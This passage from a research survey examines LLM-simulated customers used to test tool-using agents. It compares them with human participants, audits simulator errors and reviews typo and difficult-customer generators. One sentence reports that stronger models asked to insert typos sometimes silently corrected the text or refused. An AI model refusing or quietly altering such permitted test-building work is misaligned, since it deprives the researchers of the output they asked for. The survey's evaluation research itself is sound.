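The study did not vary these habits one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes to the agent's success. Kantharuban and Mueller analysed conversations from this study and blamed the user for only about a fifth of the failures with people. So if people make the task harder, they probably do so mainly by giving the agent more chances to make its own mistakes, for instance by saying so little that it has to guess.

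### Higher success, with four exceptions

The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the human figure is about 4 points with 495 conversations. But 77.8% is the highest of the 31 simulator results, so the gap for a typical simulator is smaller.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4–84.4% of the time on τ-bench when three leading models played the customer. They compare this with 63.6% with human customers, the same figure GPT-5.2 achieved in the earlier study. If they reused that figure, part of the apparent 20-point gap comes from the better agent.

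The agent succeeded less often with each of the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following. These models struggle to play a complicated part, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Such failures are simulator errors, so the lower success rates don't show that the simulators captured how difficult real customers are.

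Zhou and colleagues cite the fine-tuned models' low index scores as support. That description fits three of the four reasonably well, but CoSER-8B scored 67.2, higher than 13 of the 27 general-purpose simulators, and its calibration error was lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's. Someone would have to read its failed conversations to find out whether it stopped following its instruction or was difficult in the way people can be.

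A simulator can even produce the right success rate by combining two faults. Suppose an agent solves 77.8% of tasks with an overly helpful simulated customer. If that customer also ruins 18% of the conversations that would have succeeded, by forgetting a request or slipping into the wrong role, the agent's success rate drops to about 64%. This is almost exactly the rate with real people, although the simulated customer is no more realistic than before.

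Fine-tuning itself may not be the cause. Phan and colleagues found that simulators trained to imitate users came within 10.3 points of the human success rate, while small general-purpose models fell 14.9 and 16.0 points below it. *OdysSim* (2026) reports a fine-tuned simulator with a reaction score of 93.2, about the same as people's. Its overall index score was still slightly lower than that of DeepSeek-V3.1, which did better on calibration and the survey.

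### A more human persona that lowered the score

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator less polite and less forthcoming by changing its prompt. They tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, half retail and half airline, with a new prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
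|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in the first two messages (% of total) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Requests for clarification (%) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages with long dashes (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotion (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Change of approach (%) | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Reaction score | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
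| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved closer to the human figures. Uncertainty had been close to the human level, but it doubled. Although the simulator was prompted to show frustration, its rate of emotional language fell by almost half. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the agent's results with this simulated customer, which was meant to be more human, predicted its results with people less accurately.

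Almost all of the fall in the index came from the reaction score and the calibration error, and both are noisy on 50 tasks. The similarity formula depends on the ratio between two rates, so a small change in a rare behaviour can shift the result a lot. The drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers that measure's similarity from 100 to 70 and takes 10 points off the reaction score. If a conversation contains about eight customer messages, 50 conversations contain 400, and the drop amounts to two or three messages. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.102 on the full set of tasks but 0.18 on these 50.

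The trial therefore gives good evidence that a list of human traits in the prompt doesn't reliably produce human behaviour, and weaker evidence that such a list does harm. The trial tested only one prompt, which was written by hand. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports large gains in the same behavioural scores from personas evolved by automated search.

With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini used emotional language in 1.3% of messages, the same rate as people on these tasks. Frustration seems to be rare in this kind of chat, or at least people rarely put it into words, so a simulator that complained at every setback would be as unrealistic as one that never complained.

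### When the customer and the automatic check disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers were only weakly associated with the results of τ-bench's automatic check (0.168 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were nearly the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

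Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic check misses much of what users care about. It accepts only one final state, so it can reject another reasonable solution. Later audits also found faults in some of the τ-bench tasks and their checks. The check's result can also differ from the user's judgment when company policy forbids what the customer wants, because the agent passes by refusing and the customer may leave without a refund. The survey had a separate answer for such cases, and 81% of the conversations where participants chose it had passed the check.

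Participants can be wrong too. They see what the agent tells them and may not notice that it has returned the wrong lamp. A participant who overlooked the second request in the instruction would also report success, because the agent did everything they asked for. In that case the failed check is the only sign of the participant's error. The survey figures don't show how often the check was wrong rather than the participant.

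Simulated users are no substitute for surveying people either. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

### What the word counts miss

Most of the behavioural measures come from word lists and simple text patterns, which are easy to reproduce but crude. For example, the word "instead" counts as a sign that the customer is changing approach. One participant made an ordinary exchange request for the same luggage set "just in red instead", and the pattern would presumably count it. Long dashes count towards communication style, although they are unlikely to affect what the agent does.

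The error-reaction score has a more basic weakness, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It covers all of the customer's messages, and nobody checked whether the agent had just made an error, so it measures how often customers sound annoyed or try something else, whatever the reason. In the airline conversation about the wrong reservation, the customer does react to an error, but Zhou and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and it doesn't show how common such reactions are.

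None of the measures directly counts user errors, such as giving a wrong number, contradicting an earlier message or skipping a request. A simulator could therefore score 100 on all four behavioural dimensions without ever making a mistake.

All the human conversations were with GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five simulators, but they had no human conversations with that agent for comparison. The simulators' ranking stayed nearly the same, while their calibration changed much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error, measured against the same human results, fell from 0.339 to 0.105. How well a simulator predicts success evidently depends on the agent too.

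The participants were also playing a role, as in the four-country study, but they could stop whenever they liked. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user is told to end the conversation only once it has achieved its goal, so it can't quit because a return isn't worth the trouble.

### Where the human studies agree

A third study, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), compares people with simulated users on a different kind of task. In it, 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of learning with an AI assistant. The assistant had no database to change, and there was no single correct outcome. The study had fewer participants than the other two but far more conversations, 2,124 with people and 1,856 with simulated users based on GPT models.

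| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline | Planning, without tools |
| Politeness, simulated v. people | 39.2% v. 19.9% of messages | 49.0% v. 15.3% of messages (GPT-4o) | 99.8% v. 4.7% of conversations |
| Length of user messages | Similar on average | Far fewer short messages from GPT-4o | 178 v. 37 tokens |
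| Agent's success | Too high on easy and moderate tasks, too low on the hardest | Too high with most general-purpose simulators | Not measured |

All three found simulated users much more polite than people. Wang and colleagues also found that simulated users gave the assistant positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, while people gave no feedback at all in 71.7%. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people. People also reported more false statements by the assistant. That difference is hard to interpret, because participants checked their own conversations while outside annotators checked the simulated ones, and people and simulated users did not always talk to the same assistant models.

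The two τ-bench studies agree that simulated customers make many tasks look easier than they are. In the four-country study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent solved 50.0% of tasks with simulated users and 45.2% with people in the United States. That gap of 4.8 points is smaller than the 14 points between people and the most favourable simulator in the larger study. The studies may differ on the hardest tasks, which simulated users made look harder in the four-country study, although part of that result is probably luck. The larger study has better difficulty groups, but its calibration error adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result.

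The studies disagree on the length and structure of conversations. In planning tasks, simulated users wrote nearly five times as much per message as people and took fewer turns, 3.8 compared with 4.4. They often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people were more likely to build one step by step. Zhou and colleagues also call simulators too wordy. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no difference in average length, even though they too used GPT-4o as the customer and τ-bench as the test.

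Part of the explanation may be that Seshadri and colleagues gave both kinds of user the same opening line, a greeting with the customer's email address. This removed the message in which a simulator has the most freedom to give all the information it has been given. Averages can also hide differences in message length, since two messages of 13 words have the same average as one of 3 words and one of 23. A designer who compared only the averages could approve a simulator that almost never sends the very short replies that make up 29% of people's messages.

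## Audits of transcripts for errors nobody scripted

A transcript audit compares each simulated user only with its own task instruction, so it costs less than comparing simulated users with people, which takes hundreds of paid participants. An annotator or a judge model reads a finished conversation, marks every message where the simulated user departs from the instruction, and decides whether each departure was critical or benign.

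For τ²-Bench, Barres and colleagues audited 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 (April 2025) played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation using the general guidelines for simulated users, the task's instruction and the full transcript, including tool calls. They checked whether each user message followed the guidelines and the instruction, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently.

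| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

More than half of the retail errors broke rules about the form of the conversation, for instance by mixing a tool call with ordinary text, and agents could usually recover from them. The critical errors were mostly missing requests and early endings. In one conversation, the agent asked the customer to confirm a list of changes to an order, because it could make them only once. The simulated customer confirmed, thanked the agent and sent the stop signal in the same message. That ended the conversation before the agent could change anything, so the automatic check recorded a failure.

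In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a mock phone and tools for reading its status bar or turning off airplane mode. When the agent asks about the signal, the simulator can look it up instead of inventing an answer. In all eight errors in this domain, the customer ended the conversation for a transfer to a human before the agent had made the transfer. Barres and colleagues credit the tools with the lower error rate. The drop in total errors is too large to be chance, but three critical errors in 50 conversations are compatible with a true critical error rate from 2% to 16%.

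### Why the published rates differ so much

Other audits report error rates from about 1% to more than 80%. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 airline conversations from the original τ-bench. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain to the same family of benchmarks and had two annotators with customer-service expertise read two conversations for each of its 97 tasks. *AppWorld-UL* reviewed 312 answers from its simulated user. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench to Japanese and tested three candidates for the role of customer, each with three agents.

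| Audit | Model playing the user | Unit | Any error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, airline | GPT-4.1 | Conversation | 47% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, airline | GPT-4o | Conversation | 22% | – |
| Shi and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | Conversation | – | 2.1% |
| *AppWorld-UL* | GPT-5.5 | Answer | 1.3% | – |
| Yano and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Conversation | 54–63% | 18–24% |
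| Yano and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | Conversation | 66–78% | 34–50% |
| Yano and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Conversation | 70–84% | 42–52% |

Some of this spread comes from what the auditors counted. The AppWorld-UL figure, 4 wrong answers out of 312, is a rate per message. If a simulator made independent errors at that rate, about 10% of conversations with eight user messages would contain one. The two airline audits also counted different kinds of errors. Of the 47 errors that Barres and colleagues found, 19 broke rules about the form of the conversation, a type of error that Kim and colleagues do not list. Without those 19, Barres and colleagues found 28 errors per 100 conversations and Kim and colleagues found 22, a difference that chance could explain.

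For *VitaBench*, a benchmark of food delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, the Meituan LongCat Team (2025) had two annotators rate how faithfully the simulated user kept to its information in 100 conversations. The average was 9.48 out of 10, which could include five completely ruined conversations if the other 95 were nearly perfect. The team considers it a harmless variation when a customer who cannot eat spicy food says they prefer food that isn't spicy. But an agent may reasonably trade a preference against price or distance, and then it would order a meal the customer can't eat. The team separately analyzed 76 criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 failed to meet as the agent, and attributed seven of the failures (9.2%) to the simulated user.

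The choice of simulator model strongly affects how often critical errors occur. J-tau gives the cleanest evidence because Yano and colleagues changed the simulator while keeping the agent the same. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 23.9% of conversations contained a critical error when GLM-5.2 also played the customer, compared with about 50% when either Qwen model did. Changing the agent mattered less. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, the critical error rate ranged from 18.3% to 23.9% across the three agents. The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, had the lowest rate with every simulator, perhaps because its conversations failed before the customer had much chance to make an error.

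The language of the simulator's guidelines also affected how often failures were blamed on the simulated customer. J-tau gives the customer its guidelines in Japanese. When Yano and colleagues replaced them with English ones and still had the customer speak Japanese, retail failures blamed on the customer fell by about half or more for all five agents they tested. Most of these failures had occurred because the customer ended the conversation too soon, and only the guidelines explain when to end it. GLM-5.2's success rate as the agent rose from 81.6% to 89.2%, which moved it from just behind Qwen3.5-397B to just ahead. The gaps between the two agents are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer choosing between them could easily have picked a different one depending on the language of the guidelines.

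A detailed script can also prevent errors. In τ-Knowledge, rules specify what the simulated customer does at the points that decide the task's outcome. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model improvises only between these points, which probably helps explain why only 4 of 194 conversations contained a critical error.

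The judge's effect is harder to isolate. Kim and colleagues found that a language model judge missed many of the simulator's failures, so they relied on people. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify each failed conversation by whether the agent, the simulated user or the benchmark caused the failure. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and simulated user, the judge attributed failures in 43 of 834 conversations (5%) to the simulated user, far below the 23.9% with critical errors. But the agent failed only 85 of the 834, about 10%. If the two sets of conversations were comparable, the agent must have passed more than half of those with a supposedly critical error.

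Different definitions may explain part of this discrepancy. Barres and colleagues call an error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task. Yano and colleagues count errors that affect the evaluation result, a wording that would also include errors that help a poor agent pass.

### Errors that help the agent

Simulator errors are most visible when they make a good agent fail. In one conversation that Kim and colleagues describe, the customer, according to the instruction, did not remember the reservation number. The simulated customer said so at first, but when the agent replied that it needed the number to continue, the customer claimed to remember it and began making numbers up. An agent that looks up an invented number finds nothing, and may abandon a task that it could have completed by searching the customer's account. In another conversation, the customer was supposed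 to add a carry-on bag after booking a flight, but never mentioned it, even when the agent asked whether there was anything else. If the correct final state includes the bag, no agent could have passed.

Errors in the other direction are easier to miss. Suppose a designer instructs the simulated Dana Whitfield to give the floor lamp's order number first and to correct it only when the agent reads out the contents of the order, but the model gives the correct number from the start. An agent that never checks anything then returns the desk lamp and passes, although the task was meant to catch such agents. The simulator could also give the wrong number as scripted but correct it as soon as the agent says it has found the order, before the agent has read anything out.

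Shi and colleagues warn that many simulators are "unwitting oracles", because their prompts lead them to reveal what will happen later in the conversation. A simulated traveller who knows that the first flight will be unavailable might say at the start which other flight would do. The agent then doesn't need to discover the problem or ask about alternatives. AppWorld-UL makes a related criticism of benchmarks in which the simulated user compares the agent's work with the correct answer and tells it what to fix. Real customers can also correct an agent, but they have no correct answer to compare its work with.

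Barres and colleagues class a helpful leak as benign because the agent can still complete the task. Simulated users could therefore be giving answers away even in a benchmark with no critical errors. The blame analysis in J-tau would also miss leaks that help the agent succeed, since GPT-5.6 Sol examined only failed conversations. The published critical-error rates mostly indicate how far simulators might lower an agent's score, and give little idea of how far they might raise it.

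### What repeated trials do to a small error rate

Simulator errors lower pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, much more than they lower an ordinary success rate. If the errors are independent and always make the trial fail, a perfect agent's pass^k is its single-trial success rate raised to the power k. The table shows the results for the critical-error rates from the audits and for the earlier example of one ruined conversation in twenty.

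| Fatal error rate | One trial | Four trials | Eight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (banking) | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% (example) | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 6% (telecom) | 94% | 78% | 61% |
| 13% (airline) | 87% | 57% | 33% |

These are the highest scores a perfect agent could expect if both assumptions hold, but neither is quite realistic. Errors are unlikely to be equally common in every task, because a long instruction with several conditions has more details for the simulator to miss. If half the tasks had a fatal error rate of 10% and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but a perfect agent would score (0.9⁸ + 1) / 2, or about 72%, over eight trials. If one task in twenty always had a fatal error and the rest never did, it would score 95% for any number of trials. With an average error rate of 5%, 66% is the lowest score a perfect agent would expect over eight trials,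 and any unevenness between tasks raises it.

Not every critical error is fatal, and the success rates of strong agents put a rough upper limit on how many conversations contain a fatal one. An agent can't succeed in a conversation that the simulator has made impossible, unless a second error rescues the agent. In J-tau, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 99.4% of telecom conversations with GLM-5.2 as the customer, so fatal errors can have affected at most about 0.6% of them. It succeeded in 90.7% of conversations in the airline tasks, so the limit there is 9.3%. This check takes no extra work, and the limit gets tighter as agents improve.

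The remaining simulator errors also matter more as agents improve. When GLM-5.2 was the agent in J-tau's retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulated customer and only 23 to the agent. For llm-jp-4.1-33b, a weaker Japanese model, it attributed 21 of 108 failures to the customer and 79 to the agent. A developer can learn a lot from a weak agent's failures even if the simulator is unreliable, but the same simulator may be responsible for most of a strong agent's failures.

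The VitaBench team says it runs each task several times to reduce the effect of simulator errors. More runs make the average less variable but don't remove the bias those errors cause. If the simulator ruins 5% of conversations, a perfect agent's average success rate will settle at 95% as the number of runs grows.

### Simulators that agree with one another

A benchmark designer can also swap the model that plays the user and see whether the agent's score changes. *AppWorld-UL* includes such a test. Its simulated user works from a list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches one on the list, the model paraphrases the listed answer. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide.

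A GPT-5.5 agent completed 39.2% of tasks when GPT-4.1 played the user, 44.5% when GPT-5 did and 41.8% when GPT-5.5 did. A task counted as complete only if the agent also asked all the necessary questions. With 516 tasks, chance could account for much of this 5.3-point range. The design seems to achieve its aim of making the score depend little on which model plays the user.

This doesn't show that the agent would get a similar score with people. All three simulators came from OpenAI and worked from the same prompt and list of answers, so they could easily share faults. In one task, the agent has to find out which of two notes about exercise to attach to an email. All three models are given the answer. A person might reply "the one I wrote last week", or might have forgotten that there were two. If the simulators never do this, the agent's scores with them will be similar and may all be too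 high.

In the comparison with 451 people, the agent had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Comparing only those simulators would have shown differences between them, but not that they erred in the same direction. Agreement between simulators is useful for ruling out one source of variation, but only conversations with people can reveal an error that all the simulators share.

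### Obeying a script and resembling a person

A perfect audit score means that the simulated user did everything it was instructed to do and nothing that the instruction ruled out. People don't behave like that, even when researchers pay them to follow instructions. Kantharuban and Mueller's figures indicate that the people playing the customer caused about 8% of all conversations to fail, while the failure and blame rates in the four-country study imply about a third. These estimates are rough and far apart, but by either one, people would do worse in an audit than the simulated customers in τ-Knowledge.

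A simulator with the same critical-error rate as people could still make different errors. For example, nobody playing a customer mixes tool calls with ordinary text. A person who approves a change to an order and says thank you will probably stay in the chat long enough to see whether the agent makes the change. Some errors look human, such as forgetting to ask for a bag. Kim and colleagues also describe a simulated traveller who asked for particular seats and didn't notice that the agent's booking summary left them out. They count this as a simulator error because the traveller should have followed up. Many real travellers would have missed the omission too, and a test should catch an agent that confirms a booking without the requested seats.

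Auditors can therefore end up penalising realistic behaviour. The prompt that Yano and colleagues gave to GPT-5.6 Sol lists "misinformation, contradictions, uncooperative loops" as examples of suspicious behaviour by the simulated user. This suits their purpose of separating the agent's failures from the benchmark's. But real customers do all three, so a designer who chose the simulator with the fewest such faults would be selecting against the behaviour that makes customers difficult.

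Measures that make simulators follow instructions more closely can have the same effect. The mock phone in τ²-Bench prevents the simulated customer from inventing a signal strength. It also gives the customer a correct reading every time, while a person might look at the Wi-Fi symbol and report that the mobile signal is fine. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack many features of real ones, including differences in expertise, colloquial language, and ungrammatical or ambiguous messages. These omissions would not count as simulator errors in their audit.

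The AppWorld-UL review comes closest to testing whether simulated users resemble people, because its reviewers judged whether a person would have given a similar answer. However, they assumed that this person had the same list of answers as the simulator, so the comparison leaves out customers who have forgotten the answer or misunderstood the question. The reviewers also relied on their own idea of what people say, without records of real replies.

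Obedience still matters when designers inject mistakes on purpose, because their tests work only if the simulated user makes those mistakes. Some evidence suggests that this is harder for models than being helpful. *VitaBench* also rated how well simulated users kept to five personality types. The average was 9.34 out of 10, with cooperative customers the most consistent and scattered ones harder to control. The team links this difference to language models' tendency to collaborate. The same tendency could lead a simulated Dana to give the right order number when her script calls for the wrong one, and an audit that looks only for errors harmful to the agent would miss this.

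## Scripted typos, unfinished messages and impatience

A designer who doesn't trust a language model to make mistakes on request can let it write a clean message and then use a program to add errors. This works well for typos, because a few lines of code can delete, add or replace a letter or swap two adjacent letters, although it is harder to produce the typos that people make.

### Typos that follow the keyboard

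Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, present MulTypo, a generator that makes these same four changes in ways that reflect how people type. A wrong letter always comes from a neighbouring key. MulTypo swaps two letters only if different hands would type them, because such swaps tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. "Furiously" can become "furioulsy" because the left hand types the s and the right hand the l. Long words get more typos than short ones, and errors fall more often towards the middle or end of a word than at its start.

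To test whether MulTypo's typos look natural, Zhao and colleagues showed 30 sentences to at least 15 people per language. Half the sentences had typos from MulTypo and half had random ones. English readers judged the typos natural in an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 random ones. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of 12 languages, but Arabic readers slightly preferred the random typos. A third of the sentences had typos in 70% of their words, so some rejections of MulTypo sentences were to be expected. Readers judged by eye, without records of real typing to compare with.

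The language models that Zhao and colleagues tested also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with random ones. The researchers suggest this may be because the models' training data, which people wrote, contained similar typos. A benchmark that scrambles letters at random would therefore make an agent look more fragile than it is. Realistic typos still reduced performance somewhat. On mathematical word problems, the average score of the Qwen models fell from about 40 to about 27 when 70% of the words had typos. But these were open models with at most 13 billion parameters, answering questions without tools.

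MulTypo never changes a word that contains a digit, because changing a number in a math problem would change the correct answer. In a retail task, the same rule would exclude typos in order numbers, which are the typos most likely to matter. An agent can usually guess what "desk lanp" means, but not that W4410972 should have been W4410927.

### Most slips never reach the agent

People also correct themselves while typing. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents Typoist, a model that simulates a typist's eyes, finger and memory. Its errors follow Reason's three classes. The finger can hit the wrong key or tap twice (a slip), the typist can forget to type a letter (a lapse), or the typist can read a typo as correct (a mistake). A controller determines when the simulated typist looks up from the keys and whether they go back to fix an error.

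Shi, Zhu and colleagues compared the model with recordings of people. In a laboratory, 30 Finnish typists corrected errors amounting to 9.38% of their keystrokes and left 0.56% uncorrected, so they fixed about 94% of their errors. Online volunteers, who contributed 5,140 typing samples, corrected 4.95% and left 3.44%, so they fixed only 59%. The two groups made errors at similar rates, but the volunteers left six times as many in the text. The laboratory typists were told to submit sentences without errors, and the volunteers probably had less reason to care.

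A 13-word message, the average length in the four-country retail study, takes roughly 65 keystrokes. It would contain about two typos at the volunteers' rate, while only about one message in three would contain any at the laboratory rate. Both groups were copying sentences. Customers write their own and may misspell words they don't know, so the typo rate in real chat could fall outside this range.

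The mix of errors also varies between populations, so even a detailed model of the typist needs data from the population it is meant to represent. Among the volunteers, wrong letters were the most common error left in the text (1.78%), followed by extra letters (0.97%) and missing ones (0.94%). Swapped letters were rare (0.08%), so a generator that chose equally among the four changes would produce far too many swaps. In a study of people who averaged 79 years old and could not correct their errors, missing letters were the most common error (10.8%). Typoist left about as many errors as the laboratory typists but more than the volunteers (5.56% compared with 3.44%), and far too many of its errors were wrong letters.

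Another approach is to collect typos that people failed to catch. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) gathered 9,370 English typos from Wikipedia's edit history, where later revisions had corrected them. Customers also miss typos in their messages, but Wikipedia editors are probably more careful than someone requesting a refund on a phone.

### Typos in chat logs and in tests of agents

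No one seems to have published a rate for typos alone in conversations between people and chatbots or tool-using agents. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They ran a rule-based grammar checker on 1,000 real chatbot conversations and on simulated conversations about the same tasks, but the checker also flags errors other than typos.

| User | Error rate |
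|---|---|
| People | 9.17 |
| UserLM | 10.77 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 9.91 |
| GPT-5.2, persona written for the task | 6.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 2.06 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 2.00 |

People made more than four times as many errors as GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3. GPT-5.2 with a generic persona came close to the human average, but its errors were distributed differently across conversations. UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, matched the human distribution best. The totals don't show whether any simulator made the same errors as people. In a separate experiment with live group chats, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found that people made about twice as many spelling errors as language models, although one model, Qwen2.5-14B, nearly reached the human rate.

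Tests on tool-using agents suggest that typos do little damage. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on altered versions of 199 tasks. One group of changes, which included typos in the request and rewordings of the request and the tools' descriptions, lowered success by less than 5 percentage points for every model. That figure is an average over four kinds of change, so typos alone could have lowered success somewhat more. By comparison, misleading information about tools lowered success by about 40 points, and tools that failed on the first call lowered it by about 30. Each task was a single message, so the agent could not ask what the user meant, and the tests could not show whether a typo would cause trouble later in a conversation.

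*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests agents over whole conversations by adding disturbances to the user's side of τ²-Bench and VitaBench. Agents were again more sensitive to faulty tools than to these user disturbances. The paper suggests this may be partly because simulated users are hard to control, in which case some planned disturbances may not have taken full effect.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues used the older GPT-4o-mini to add typos to requests because the stronger models they tried tended to correct the text silently or refuse. A designer who upgrades the simulator's model but keeps the same prompt could therefore lose the typos without noticing.

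### A difficult customer built from separate parts

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) start with a cooperative simulated user in the style of τ-bench, played by GPT-4.1-mini. Separate modules, most of them further calls to a language model, then make this user difficult by changing what the user wants or says. Shim and colleagues drew the four difficult behaviours from marketing research on difficult customers and from logs of people using chatbots.

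The first is asking for something the agent can't provide. Before the conversation starts, a model reads the customer's goal and adds three requests that no tool supports, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option. The agent should decline these and complete the rest.

To create a digression, the simulator picks a random persona and writes a remark or question that fits it, such as asking where to go first on a trip. It merges this with the customer's ordinary message. Another model call checks whether the agent responded to the digression, and if it didn't, the customer complains.

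The simulated customer can become impatient when the agent admits that it has failed, or when the customer has supplied everything and the task still isn't finished. The customer then insults the agent, threatens to complain publicly or tells it to hurry up. Each such failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical until the end.

The fourth behaviour is sending incomplete messages, which the simulator produces in two ways. A model may shorten "I want to reserve a train for 2 people" to "Book train, 2", guided by five fragments that real people sent to chatbots, some with typos such as "Hi ther". Or a program may cut the message off at a random point, leaving "I want to res", as if the customer had pressed send too early. The simulator records the missing part as unsent, so the customer supplies it later.

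Only this last behaviour is clearly a user error. Asking for an unavailable service may come from a false belief about what the agent can do. Someone who chats about a holiday or loses patience may make the agent's job harder but hasn't necessarily said anything wrong.

### How much success fell

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. Each agent attempted every task four times with each kind of user. The table gives success rates in per cent, with MultiWOZ first and τ-bench second.

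| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 41.7 | 89.3 / 39.5 | 90.7 / 45.1 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 / 12.0 | 16.9 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 26.7 / 8.8 | 14.7 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b | 77.8 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 36.8 | 57.3 / 32.3 | 69.4 / 37.6 | 69.9 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b | 48.3 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 20.4 | 41.0 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
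| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 14.7 | 47.5 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 16.4 |

Digressions did the most harm, reducing agents' success rates by an average of 29% relative to their rates with cooperative users. Based on the published figures, the average reductions were about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable requests and 11% for impatience.

Incomplete messages lowered Qwen3-30b-a3b's score by 22 points on MultiWOZ. On τ-bench it scored slightly higher with them, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Shim and colleagues suggest the results differ because τ-bench gives the agent full tool documentation from the start, while in their version of MultiWOZ the agent has to look it up. When messages were incomplete, agents more often skipped the lookup and made up the names of the tools' inputs.

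The test's step limit also contributed to the loss. A conversation failed if the agent used up 30 steps, including both messages and tool calls, before finishing. Users complained when agents ignored their digressions, and all the agents apologised more to angry customers, both of which used up steps. When Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50, Qwen3-30b-a3b succeeded with 47.8% of cooperative users and 34.3% of those who sent incomplete messages. They conclude that the limit doesn't account for the difference between the two kinds of user. A substantial gap did remain, but it shrank from 22.2 percentage points to 13.5, so the limit probably explains a good part of the original gap for this agent.

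Newer agents seem to cope much better. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the same four behaviours on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four domains. Across the 32 combinations, success fell in 18, stayed the same in 3 and rose in 11. On average, it fell by only 1.7 points. The largest fall was 14.2 points, for GPT-5.4 with digressing users in the telecom tasks.

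### Prompts, modules and nine annotators

A simpler method is to describe the behaviour in the simulated user's prompt and leave the rest to the model. Shim and colleagues compared this with their modules by testing a GPT-4.1-mini agent on users who combined two difficult behaviours. On MultiWOZ, the agent's success rate fell from 93.5% with a cooperative user to an average of 88.3% with the prompt alone, and from 92.7% to 80.9% with the modules. In one of the six combinations, digressions with unavailable requests, the agent did slightly worse with the prompt-only user.

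The modules' advantage is that they don't rely on the customer model to determine when the simulated user is difficult. A program written to cut a message in half does so every time. But a larger drop in the agent's success rate doesn't make a simulated user more realistic. A prompt can also make the user too difficult, since simulators sometimes exaggerate their assigned traits.

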